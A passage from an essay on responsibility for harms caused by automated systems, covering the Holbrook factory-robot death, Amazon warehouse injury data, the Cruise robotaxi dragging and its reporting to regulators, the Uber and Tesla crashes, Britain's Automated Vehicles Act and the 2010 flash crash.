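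Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe two ways to reduce the amount of moral control a machine needs. One is safety engineering, which surrounds the machine with barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage. A fixed speed limit near people would be an example. The other is social control, which uses rules to change the conditions in which the machine works. If the company kept people out of the robots' aisles, the robots could cut corners without putting anyone at risk.

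### Gaps worth keeping, and whether to keep the concept

Danaher later argued, in 2022, that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. According to Da Silva, this argument concerns tragic choices, in which even the right action causes harm that seems to call for a response. We can deny that such choices exist, make people bear the burden of choosing, or delegate the choice to someone or something else. Danaher thinks delegating to a machine is sometimes best, even if it leaves nobody responsible, partly because a machine feels no anguish about choosing.

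This might apply to a robot whose brakes fail and which must swerve towards one worker or another. We might prefer that no human has to live with that decision. But it doesn't apply to Ana's fall. A company would be wrong to call that a tragic choice, because the robot could have driven slowly and delivered 40 fewer boxes an hour, which was a good alternative.

Some recent work suggests changing our concept of responsibility instead of filling the gaps. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) attributes the problem to how we think about responsibility rather than to advanced technology. According to the paper, it is still unsettled how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactive attitudes such as resentment. This fits what we have found, since someone who cares mainly about resentment will see a gap after a fall that was nobody's fault, while someone who cares about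 explanations may not.

Veluwenkamp's two replacements for the concept also fit the warehouse case well. The first, an epistemic responsibility gap, would arise if the developer and the company each blamed the other and Ana couldn't tell which was right. The second, a control misalignment, would arise if the floor manager heard about every fall but couldn't change the score, and the developer, who could change it, never heard about the falls.

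## Robots that injured workers and bystanders

Wanda Holbrook repaired robots at Ventra Ionia, a car-parts plant in Michigan. On 7 July 2015 she was fixing a fault on a line that made trailer hitches when a robot from the next section came in to load a part and crushed her head. Her husband William sued companies that had supplied the line or its robots. The robots followed a fixed program, so Matthias's argument about learning machines doesn't apply to them, but it was still hard to find someone liable.

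### How the accident happened

The two sides largely agreed on what happened, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021) sets out their account. Retractable walls divided the line into six zones. Robots in zone 130 placed hitches in zone 140, robots in 140 welded them, and a robot in 150 took them away. A worker who needed to enter a zone pressed a button and waited for a green light. The robots in that zone stopped and its walls rose to keep out robots from other zones, while the rest of the line kept running.

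That day a hitch sat crooked in its fixture, and the zone 150 robot got stuck reaching for it across the lowered wall. Holbrook entered zone 150 and found the problem. She should then have gone to the door of zone 140 and pressed the button there. For reasons nobody knows, she climbed over the lowered wall instead, so zone 140 still had power and the robots in zone 130 could reach into it.

Sensors in zone 140 detected whether each fixture held a hitch, but they could register a fixture as empty if its hitch moved by four millimetres. This apparently happened after Holbrook moved the stuck robot. A zone 130 robot brought in another hitch and pinned her head against the one already there. The welding robots then began work and burned her face.

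The worker's husband alleged in his complaint that the safety systems failed and that the robot should never have entered zone 140 or tried to load a full fixture, according to 12 News' *Defective robot kills factory worker; husband sues company*. Alexander and Stegmaier (2021), two lawyers writing on a product liability blog, say instead that the robot was "performing as programmed". Both descriptions are partly right. The sensors malfunctioned, but the robot then did what its program required when a fixture was empty. The program included no check for a person and relied on people using the doors and buttons.

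Within hours of the death, the line had new programming that shut down all the relevant zones whenever anyone opened a door to one of them. William argued that the line should have worked this way from the start. Holbrook had entered zone 150 through its door, so the change would probably have saved her. It would also have halted more of the line for every repair, which is presumably why nobody had chosen it before.

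### The lawsuit

William sued five companies in March 2017. According to Courthouse News, his complaint named FANUC, Nachi and Lincoln Electric as makers of the robots, and Flex-N-Gate and Prodomax as companies that had helped with installation. Prodomax was the integrator, the firm that turned separate robots into a working assembly line. Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate of Holbrook's employer, had ordered the line. According to the law firm Beasley Allen, he alleged design and manufacturing defects, breach of an implied warranty, failure to warn, and negligence.

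In 2019 a judge dismissed one robot maker from the case because none of its machines were involved, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. FANUC left by agreement in June 2021. By that September only Prodomax and Flex-N-Gate remained as defendants, and Judge Hala Jarbou had to decide which claims against them could continue.

Both companies argued that the line's software was a product. Alexander and Stegmaier point out that software companies would normally want the opposite ruling, because makers of defective products can be liable without fault. But Michigan's product liability statute replaces ordinary negligence claims and caps damages, with an exception for gross negligence. Jarbou agreed, ruling that the program was a component of the line and that William's complaint was really about the line's design, so he could not sue for ordinary negligence.

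This ruling ended the case against Flex-N-Gate, which had ordered the line. The statute barred the negligence claim, and the product claims failed because everyone agreed that Flex-N-Gate neither manufactured nor sold the line. There was no finding on whether the company had been careless. The robots' autonomy did not affect this result, because the same statute would apply to a purely mechanical assembly line.

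Prodomax had made the line, so it argued instead that Holbrook had misused it by climbing the wall. William did not contest the misuse, but under the statute, misuse protects a manufacturer only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. Prodomax's engineering manager had explained that the walls, even when lowered, were meant to stop people crossing as Holbrook did. The lowered wall stood just 37 inches above a platform in front of it. Prodomax said it had received no reports of anyone climbing over, but Jarbou held that Prodomax had foreseen the danger, since it had tried to prevent it.

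The ruling only removed a defence, so William still had to prove that the design was defective. That limits the apparent unfairness of using a safety measure as evidence against the company that installed it. Jarbou also accepted that the line might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. The Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) describes a common test of whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits, given a feasible and safer alternative. The quick reprogramming was good evidence that a safer alternative was feasible, but weaker evidence that Prodomax deserved blame, because the company had foreseen the danger and done something about it, though perhaps not enough.

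So the product claims against Prodomax survived. Sixteen days later, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan ruled on a dispute between Prodomax and Flex-N-Gate over who should pay Flex-N-Gate's legal bills. Flex-N-Gate's standard terms required Prodomax to pay them, but Prodomax's terms did not. Which terms applied depended on whether a quotation Prodomax had sent in 2013 counted as an offer, and Judge Jarbou left that question to a jury. Neither opinion settled whether Prodomax owed Holbrook's family anything, six years after her death.

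### Why her employer was not a defendant

William did not sue Ventra Ionia, which employed and trained his wife and ran the line. Under workers' compensation, an employer or its insurer pays set benefits for work injuries even if the employer was not at fault. In return, workers and their families generally give up the right to sue the employer for negligence, though they may still be able to sue if it injured someone deliberately.

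Under workers' compensation, workers don't have to prove that anyone was careless, and they can usually recover even if they were careless themselves. But the benefits typically replace only part of a worker's wages and pay nothing for pain or grief. The bar on suing employers doesn't protect outside companies, so anyone who wants full compensation has to sue whoever made or installed the machine, as in the case that Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker* describes.

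*You Can't Sue a Robot*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, presents this combination of workers' compensation and product liability as a robust way to handle factory robots. It did not work well for the Holbrooks, whose lawyer told 12 News in 2017 that their compensation claim was in dispute and that the family had been refused benefits. This left them without prompt payment and facing a long lawsuit, which the system is meant to prevent.

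The employer also faced little penalty. State inspectors issued one serious citation, over procedures for locking out machinery during maintenance, according to a summary from Michigan State University. CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot* reported a proposed fine of $7,000. The World Socialist Web Site (2017), a partisan outlet that cites federal records, reports that the company appealed and the fine was dismissed.

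If a death cost an employer only a $7,000 fine, a precaution costing $1,000 a year would pay for itself only if it prevented at least one death every seven years. In practice a death costs the employer more, partly because insurers often raise premiums after a claim. But when benefits don't cover the full loss, premiums based on those benefits won't cover it either.

Product liability can indirectly make up some of the difference, because integrators who expect to pay for accidents can charge more for dangerous lines or refuse to build them. But an integrator cannot control how an employer staffs a line, how fast it wants repairs done or whether supervisors tolerate shortcuts. Holbrook's husband recalled that she often worked ten hours a day, six or seven days a week. Nobody established that tiredness or pressure led her to climb the wall. If either did, the party most responsible for it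 was her employer, which her family could not easily sue.

### A technician in South Korea and a bystander in Arizona

In November 2023 a robot arm killed a man at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a robotics company and was checking the machine when it seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. Many news reports said the robot had mistaken him for a box of vegetables. The police were more cautious, describing a simple machine that moved boxes onto pallets and saying they were looking into both a possible defect and human error. Keeping people away from robots protects most of a plant's staff, but not those who, like this man and Holbrook, have to go in to work on the machines.

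Bystanders are in a different legal position, because they don't work for the company whose robot hurts them. Trudy Perez is suing Starship Technologies over an accident with one of its delivery robots in the autumn of 2023, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). She was 73 and working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University at the time. Perez alleges that the robot crossed in front of her, then reversed and knocked her down as she walked behind it, and that she suffered a spinal fracture, which doctors diagnosed later. According to the police report, she had a cut on her arm, and the robot drove away and then reversed a second time.

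Perez alleges that Starship failed to operate the robot safely. If the robot did reverse into her, it might have failed to detect her, or its software might have given too little weight to people behind it. A remote human monitor might also have been at fault; a lawyer told KYMA that Arizona requires such robots to have one, as well as insurance. Starship both supplied and ran the robot, so to decide whom to sue, Perez doesn't have to work out whether the developer or the deployer made the mistake. The robot's video, which Starship gave to the police, may show much of what happened.

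### Injuries from the pace of work

Unlike Holbrook's death, many warehouse injuries can't be traced to contact with a particular machine, because they build up as people repeat the same movement too fast for too long. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) found that Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones.

A severe injury here is one that makes someone miss work, such as a broken bone. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often lead to lighter duties but not to time off, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). They can still be painful and lasting.

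*ILR Review* published the study in April 2025. It draws partly on records from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019, according to International Business Times UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). The study uses a triple-difference method, which compares how much injuries change at robotic and conventional sites, then uses a further comparison to remove other influences. Simply comparing injuries at the two kinds of site could mislead, because the sites may differ in other ways. Non-severe injuries rose especially sharply in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, which suggests that pace matters.

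Whether the robots made the warehouses safer overall depends on how we weigh severe injuries against non-severe ones. If a conventional site had 20 of each a year, a similar robotic site would have 12 severe injuries and about 35 non-severe ones, based on the study's figures. The total would rise from 40 to about 47, but the robotic site would still be safer if a severe injury is at least twice as bad as a non-severe one.

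This may also explain an apparent conflict with a finding by the investigative outlet Reveal. According to Engadget, Reveal found that serious injuries were 50% *more* common at Amazon's robotic sites over the same years. If Reveal counted injuries that led to restricted duties as serious, its category included many that count as non-severe in the study. The two results would then roughly agree if non-severe injuries were about three times as common as severe ones at conventional sites.

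The researchers attribute at least part of the increase to faster work. Robots took over much of the lifting and walking, and workers described the job in online posts as less exhausting. But some also described picking targets two or three times as high as those at conventional sites. These posts are unverified and are weaker evidence than the injury records.

The study also can't show that a particular robot injured a particular person. Many of Amazon's robots work in areas closed to staff, so they could affect injuries by changing the pace of work without touching anyone. The study's data end in 2019. Amazon says its global rate of recordable injuries fell by 43% between 2019 and 2025, and its rate of injuries causing lost time by 70%, but these figures don't separate robotic sites from conventional ones. The lost-time figure also leaves out the kind of injuries that the study found had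 increased.

For every 100 non-severe injuries at a conventional site, a similar robotic site has 177. If the study's figures do reflect cause and effect, the robotic system caused the extra 77, but we don't know which 77 they are. In an ordinary civil claim, a worker would have to show that the system more likely than not caused her injury. On these figures alone, the chance that it did is 77 in 177, or just under 44%, so all 177 workers could lose even though the system injured 77 of them. A worker with records of her own pace and symptoms might do better.

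Workers' compensation avoids this problem, because a worker only has to connect her injury to her job, not to a robot. But the money can run out. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* describes an injured employee, Dixon, who was largely unable to work and feared losing her home as her settlement ran down. Product liability may help her less than it helped the Holbrooks, because Amazon develops many of its own robots and there may be no outside manufacturer to sue.

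Moral responsibility is easier to establish here than legal liability. Whoever sets a picking target may not know who will get hurt, but after seeing figures like these, they know that a faster pace is likely to injure more people, and they can lower the target. They therefore seem to meet both the knowledge and control conditions, even if no injured worker could prove a case against them.

The same robots prevent severe injuries such as broken bones by doing the heavy lifting. They could still do it at a slower pace, so preventing fractures does not justify the extra strains caused by the faster one. Slowing down might not prevent all of those strains, since the work would still be repetitive, but it should prevent some without bringing back the fractures.

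A regulator can act on a pattern of injuries without tracing any one of them to its cause. In December 2024 the US Department of Labor announced an agreement requiring Amazon to strengthen its protections against physical strain at the sites the agreement covers. The agreement did not establish that robots had caused the strain or that Amazon was liable for it.

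## The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian beneath it

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), owned the car and had programmed it to pull over after certain collisions. We know far more about this accident than about Wanda Holbrook's because the car recorded it. Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, reconstructed the crash from the car's video and sensor data. Cruise (2024) published the findings, partly redacted, with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators.

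### How the crash happened

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars crossed the junction. On the far side, a woman had stepped out against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
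|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at about 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds registers as a fault, so the car begins an immediate stop |
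| +8.8 | It comes to rest with her still underneath |

A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent estimates that drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking would have taken at least another 1.1 seconds. Even a driver who began reacting when the Nissan struck her would have needed at least 3.1 seconds, but would have had only 2.9.

Software can react faster. Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided her by braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could cross, but it checked only whether either path would conflict with the car's own. It didn't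 account for what might happen if the woman and the Nissan collided.

Whether the first impact counts against Cruise therefore depends on the standard we use, a careful human or what a machine could have done. The dragging counts against Cruise by either standard. Exponent says an alert driver would have noticed hitting something and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Why a safety rule caused the harm

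A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash, so pulling over after a collision is often sensible. But if someone may be under the car, the car should stay where it is. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software chose between these responses based partly on what the car had hit, which part of the car was struck and how severe the impact seemed.

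The software misidentified where the car had hit the woman. It used tracking data from just before the impact, when the car's laser sensors could detect little of her except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. It therefore recorded a collision with the side of the car, which triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed there even under the wrong rule. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because of the apparent fault in its wheels, and it never identified that a person was underneath.

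This looks partly like a malfunction, because the software acted on false information about the impact and the lane. But Exponent found no failed hardware or software fault that could have contributed. Given what the software had recorded, the car pursued its specified objective correctly. The intended objective was to reduce danger after a collision, which required making sure nobody was under the car before moving it, and the rule omitted that step. A better map might have prevented the dragging in this case, but the rule would still have lacked that step.

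Cruise took about three weeks to work out from driving records and simulations when the problem could recur, and explained the delay partly by how rare the circumstances were. Hardly anyone would have predicted a raised leg and a mislabelled lane, but it takes no special insight to ask what a car should do if the person it has just hit is underneath it. If general foresight is enough for blame, whoever designed and approved the rule should have asked that question. Within about five weeks of the crash, Cruise had a software update ready that would have kept the car still that night.

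### What Cruise told the regulators

Police judged the Nissan's driver most at fault, but that driver had fled. Early news reports blamed Cruise for the first impact, and its executives focused on correcting them. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had learned about the dragging. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the company planned to play officials the full video without explaining it. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

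Cruise had to give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, written reports of what happened before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that the reports of 3 and 11 October both left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and that Cruise first described this in a report on 3 November. NHTSA did have the video from the first day. A Cruise employee also told the California Public Utilities Commission by phone that the car had stopped immediately on impact, according to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

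Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and bad judgment, but said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm represented both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. That seems to conflict with the earlier finding, although a company may have reasons to settle a charge it could have contested.

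### Who answered for the driving, and who for the reports

| Consequence | Amount or effect | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| California suspends Cruise's driverless permits, October 2023 | No driverless cars on the state's roads | Driving and reporting |
| Cruise recalls its software, November 2023 | 950 units | Driving |
| Settlement with the injured woman, early 2024 | Reportedly $8–12 million | Driving |
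| California utilities regulator, June 2024 | $112,500 | Reporting |
| NHTSA civil penalty, September 2024 | $1,500,000 | Reporting |
| Federal criminal fine, November 2024 | $500,000 | Reporting |

The three fines total $2,112,500. All were for what Cruise told regulators or left out, and no regulator or court fined the company for the driving.

The settlement figure is less certain than the others because *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian* (Mathews, 2024) and *GM's Cruise Pays More Than $8 Million in Robotaxi Settlement* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) both relied on unnamed sources. If the figure is right, the woman received roughly four to six times the total of all the fines. The settlement compensated her, but it leaves open whether a court would have found Cruise liable.

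California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld a full account, the maximum penalty (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000 (California Public Utilities Commission, 2024). The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement that allowed prosecutors to revive the charge if Cruise broke its obligations within three years (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

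The suspension of Cruise's commercial permit was a heavier penalty than the fines. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave two grounds for it in its *Order of Suspension* (2023): the cars were not safe for the public, and the company had misrepresented safety information. GM then cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion and replaced nearly all its managers. We can't tell how much of that loss came from each ground. The DMV acted only after it learned of the dragging from another agency, so the concealment may have lengthened the suspension or caused it.

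NHTSA did investigate the driving. It closed the case in January 2025 without announcing a penalty, because the recall addressed the defect and Cruise had ceased operations, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

There is a good legal reason for this imbalance. To prove the reporting offence, prosecutors could compare what employees knew with what the company wrote. There was no comparable state of mind behind the car's pulling over, and a faulty rule is not in itself a crime. Honest reporting also matters for safety, because a regulator can't demand a repair if it doesn't know that a car dragged someone. Still, a company that made the same engineering mistake and reported it truthfully might have paid no fine.

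### The safety driver in Tempe

Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board during the suspension, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). A safety driver watches the road and takes over if the automation fails. An Uber test car had a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel on 18 March 2018 when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

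The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. When the software detected an imminent collision, it held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had added to avoid false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew from two people to one.

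Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures and oversight as contributing factors. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum.

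The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and its builder's reputation but harms the operator.

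One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the plane. Much of the later coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes. But the automation had left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude, then returned control to them in an emergency.

Vasquez had more control than this account may suggest. She could have put the phone down, and the safety board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact. So she partly met the control condition, and blaming her isn't entirely mistaken. But people who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention. Uber could have guarded against that much better than Vasquez could, by keeping a second person in the car or monitoring its drivers properly.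 It was unjust that she alone faced prosecution, because Uber had made her lapse both more likely and more dangerous.

The Cruise car had no one in the driver's seat to take the blame. The people closest to that role were remote assistants in Arizona. According to Cruise's interview notes, one of them saw and heard the impact, and another saw the car already pulling over. Nobody seems to have held them responsible, and they could have done little in the seven seconds before the car stopped. A safety driver in the San Francisco car might have prevented the dragging by keeping a foot on the brake. Elish's argument is therefore a good reason to ask whether the human has a realistic chance of stepping in, rather than a reason to remove the human.

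### A jury divides the fault between driver and maker

Prosecutors in Arizona treated Vasquez and Uber separately, but a civil jury can weigh a driver's fault against a company's in the same verdict. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

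In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury put the total loss at about $129 million. Tesla's share in compensatory damages was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the verdict against Tesla to about $243 million.

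Autopilot is less autonomous than the Cruise car, because the driver has to supervise it constantly. Tesla argued that McGee had overridden its speed control by pressing the accelerator. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold the system and let drivers use it on roads it was not suited to. The jury could accept much of both arguments, because McGee's bad driving did not mean that Tesla had behaved well. The outcome in Tempe did not take account of both the driver's and the company's fault in this way.

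Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The case was still pending after a round of supporting briefs in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that wants the verdict overturned. The Chamber argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of the same three states also asked the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory ones, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million.

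The Washington Legal Foundation, which also supports the appeal, argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026)). That doesn't follow, because punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved, and a company can behave very badly even when someone else contributes more to a crash. The foundation also claims that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which would be a better reason to cancel the award if the evidence supports it. Bloom, however, thought the evidence "more than supported" the verdict.

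### Naming the responsible party in advance

The Tesla case was still at the appeal stage seven years after the crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle part of the question of responsibility before a car goes on the road. Every vehicle the government authorises as self-driving must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle can travel with nobody ready to take over, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the journey.

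A person who sits in the driver's seat while the car drives itself is a "user-in-charge". The Act protects users-in-charge from prosecution for how the car drives, but they are still responsible for matters such as insurance and roadworthiness. If the car issues a proper request to take over, they must do so in time or lose their immunity.

If the car drives in a way that would be an offence for a human, the regulator can fine the responsible company, order it to make changes or suspend its authorisation, but the company isn't prosecuted for the driving. The car must meet at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, by which Cruise might escape criticism for hitting the woman but not for dragging her. The Act also makes it a crime to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information, so the kind of conduct Cruise admitted could be prosecuted in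 Britain too.

But the Act would not have helped Vasquez or McGee. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it, and both their cars needed constant supervision. Drivers remain responsible for such cars, so the moral crumple zone still exists where people are most likely to be confused about how much the car can do. The Act reduces some of that confusion by restricting the marketing of driver assistance as self-driving.

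Most of this is not yet in force. The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on detailed regulations. The government plans to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced it would bring forward permits for driverless taxis and buses so companies could start pilot services from spring 2026.

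## The 2010 flash crash and the Knight Capital losses

Financial regulations, like Britain's law on automated vehicles, specify in advance which firm is responsible for an automated system. They work better when a program breaks down, as happened at the broker Knight Capital in August 2012, than when a program does damage while working as designed, as happened in the flash crash of May 2010.

In the flash crash, the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes. No economic news could explain it. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and returned to $39.51 a minute later. Apple shares briefly traded at almost $100,000.

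### A program that used volume to measure demand

The official explanation came from the staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), centres on a mutual fund company that wanted to protect the shares it held against a fall in the market. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, so a seller gains when the index falls.

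The company left the selling to a program. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time, according to passages from the report quoted in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, said the 9% target was meant to adapt to the market's liquidity, roughly how much people can trade without moving the price. This makes sense on a calm day, when heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

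Some invented numbers illustrate the flaw. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. Fast traders buy some of these but don't want to keep them, so they trade them among themselves within seconds. Volume rises to 40,000 contracts a minute, and the program now sells 3,600, though no new buyers have come. The time needed to sell all 75,000 contracts falls from about 83 minutes to 21.

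The program's own sales can also add to the volume it responds to. If each contract it sold changed hands 12 times within a minute, it would sell 12 × 0.09 = 1.08 contracts in the next minute for each one it had just sold. Its sales would then keep growing even if no other contracts were being traded. If each contract changed hands only 10 times, the figure would be 0.9 and the effect would shrink each minute.

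The CFTC's economists called this trading "hot potato volume", according to Gary Gensler, then the agency's chairman, as quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading*. Volume had been a proxy for demand, but it stopped measuring demand once traders were mostly passing the same contracts around. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and unfilled buy orders on the exchange had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

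This is the simplest kind of misread goal, because the specified objective left out the price. The program was not much of an agent. It followed a fixed, one-sentence rule, so nobody could claim, as Matthias's manufacturers can, that it had learned something they couldn't inspect. It was harder for the company to see how other firms' programs would respond to it.

### The dispute over causes

CME Group objected that the program made less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest, but this figure compares the program with total volume, which was the misleading measure. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders and market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so others had to buy most of the 35,000. We would also expect a low share when volume is rising, because the program responds a minute late. In the first minute of heavy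 trading in our example, it sells only 900 of 40,000 contracts, or about 2%.

CME Group points out, more convincingly, that the program sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising. The same rule that supposedly caused the crash did no obvious harm once buyers had returned. This suggests that the program could do damage only in a fragile market, as the official report also says. Prices were already unusually volatile that day, partly because of worries about European debt.

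Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller never placed orders that would execute immediately, which would mean it waited for buyers to come to it. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had data from the seller, found that about half its orders were the type that would execute immediately. Their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, suggests a further cause. Traders normally buy in one market and sell in another when prices diverge, and this activity may have broken down, leaving the program to rely on buyers in the E-mini market alone.

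Many people blamed high-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. This is evidence that they didn't suddenly change their behaviour, but they may still have made the crash worse by trading as usual. The paper gives the official report little independent support, because several of the paper's authors had worked for the CFTC and the report drew on an early version of their analysis.

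Aldrich and colleagues offer more independent support. They examined the full record of orders, millisecond by millisecond, and concluded that a large sale in an unsettled market was enough to explain the crash. They also found that some reported share prices were increasingly out of date as the crash began. They couldn't tell whether these delays helped cause the crash, by scaring traders away, or only resulted from the rapid trading.

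### The man who was prosecuted

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house. Sarao had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them, a fraud known as spoofing. The orders made other traders think many people wanted to sell. On the day of the crash, they made up 20–29% of all the sell orders on the exchange, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). His program changed them more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts sold.

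Sarao cancelled these orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, shortly before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, because orders so far from the current price have little or no effect on later prices. They add that even if the crash would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

Sarao admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders that day. He made the admission in a settlement while facing 22 criminal charges, so it is weak evidence about what moved the market. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, and a court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in jail, the Los Angeles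 Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports.

Sarao's program did what he wanted, so this was deliberate misuse rather than a misread goal. That made him much easier to prosecute than the seller of the 75,000 contracts. Prosecutors had to prove that he meant to deceive other traders, not that he caused the crash.

### Who answered for the selling program

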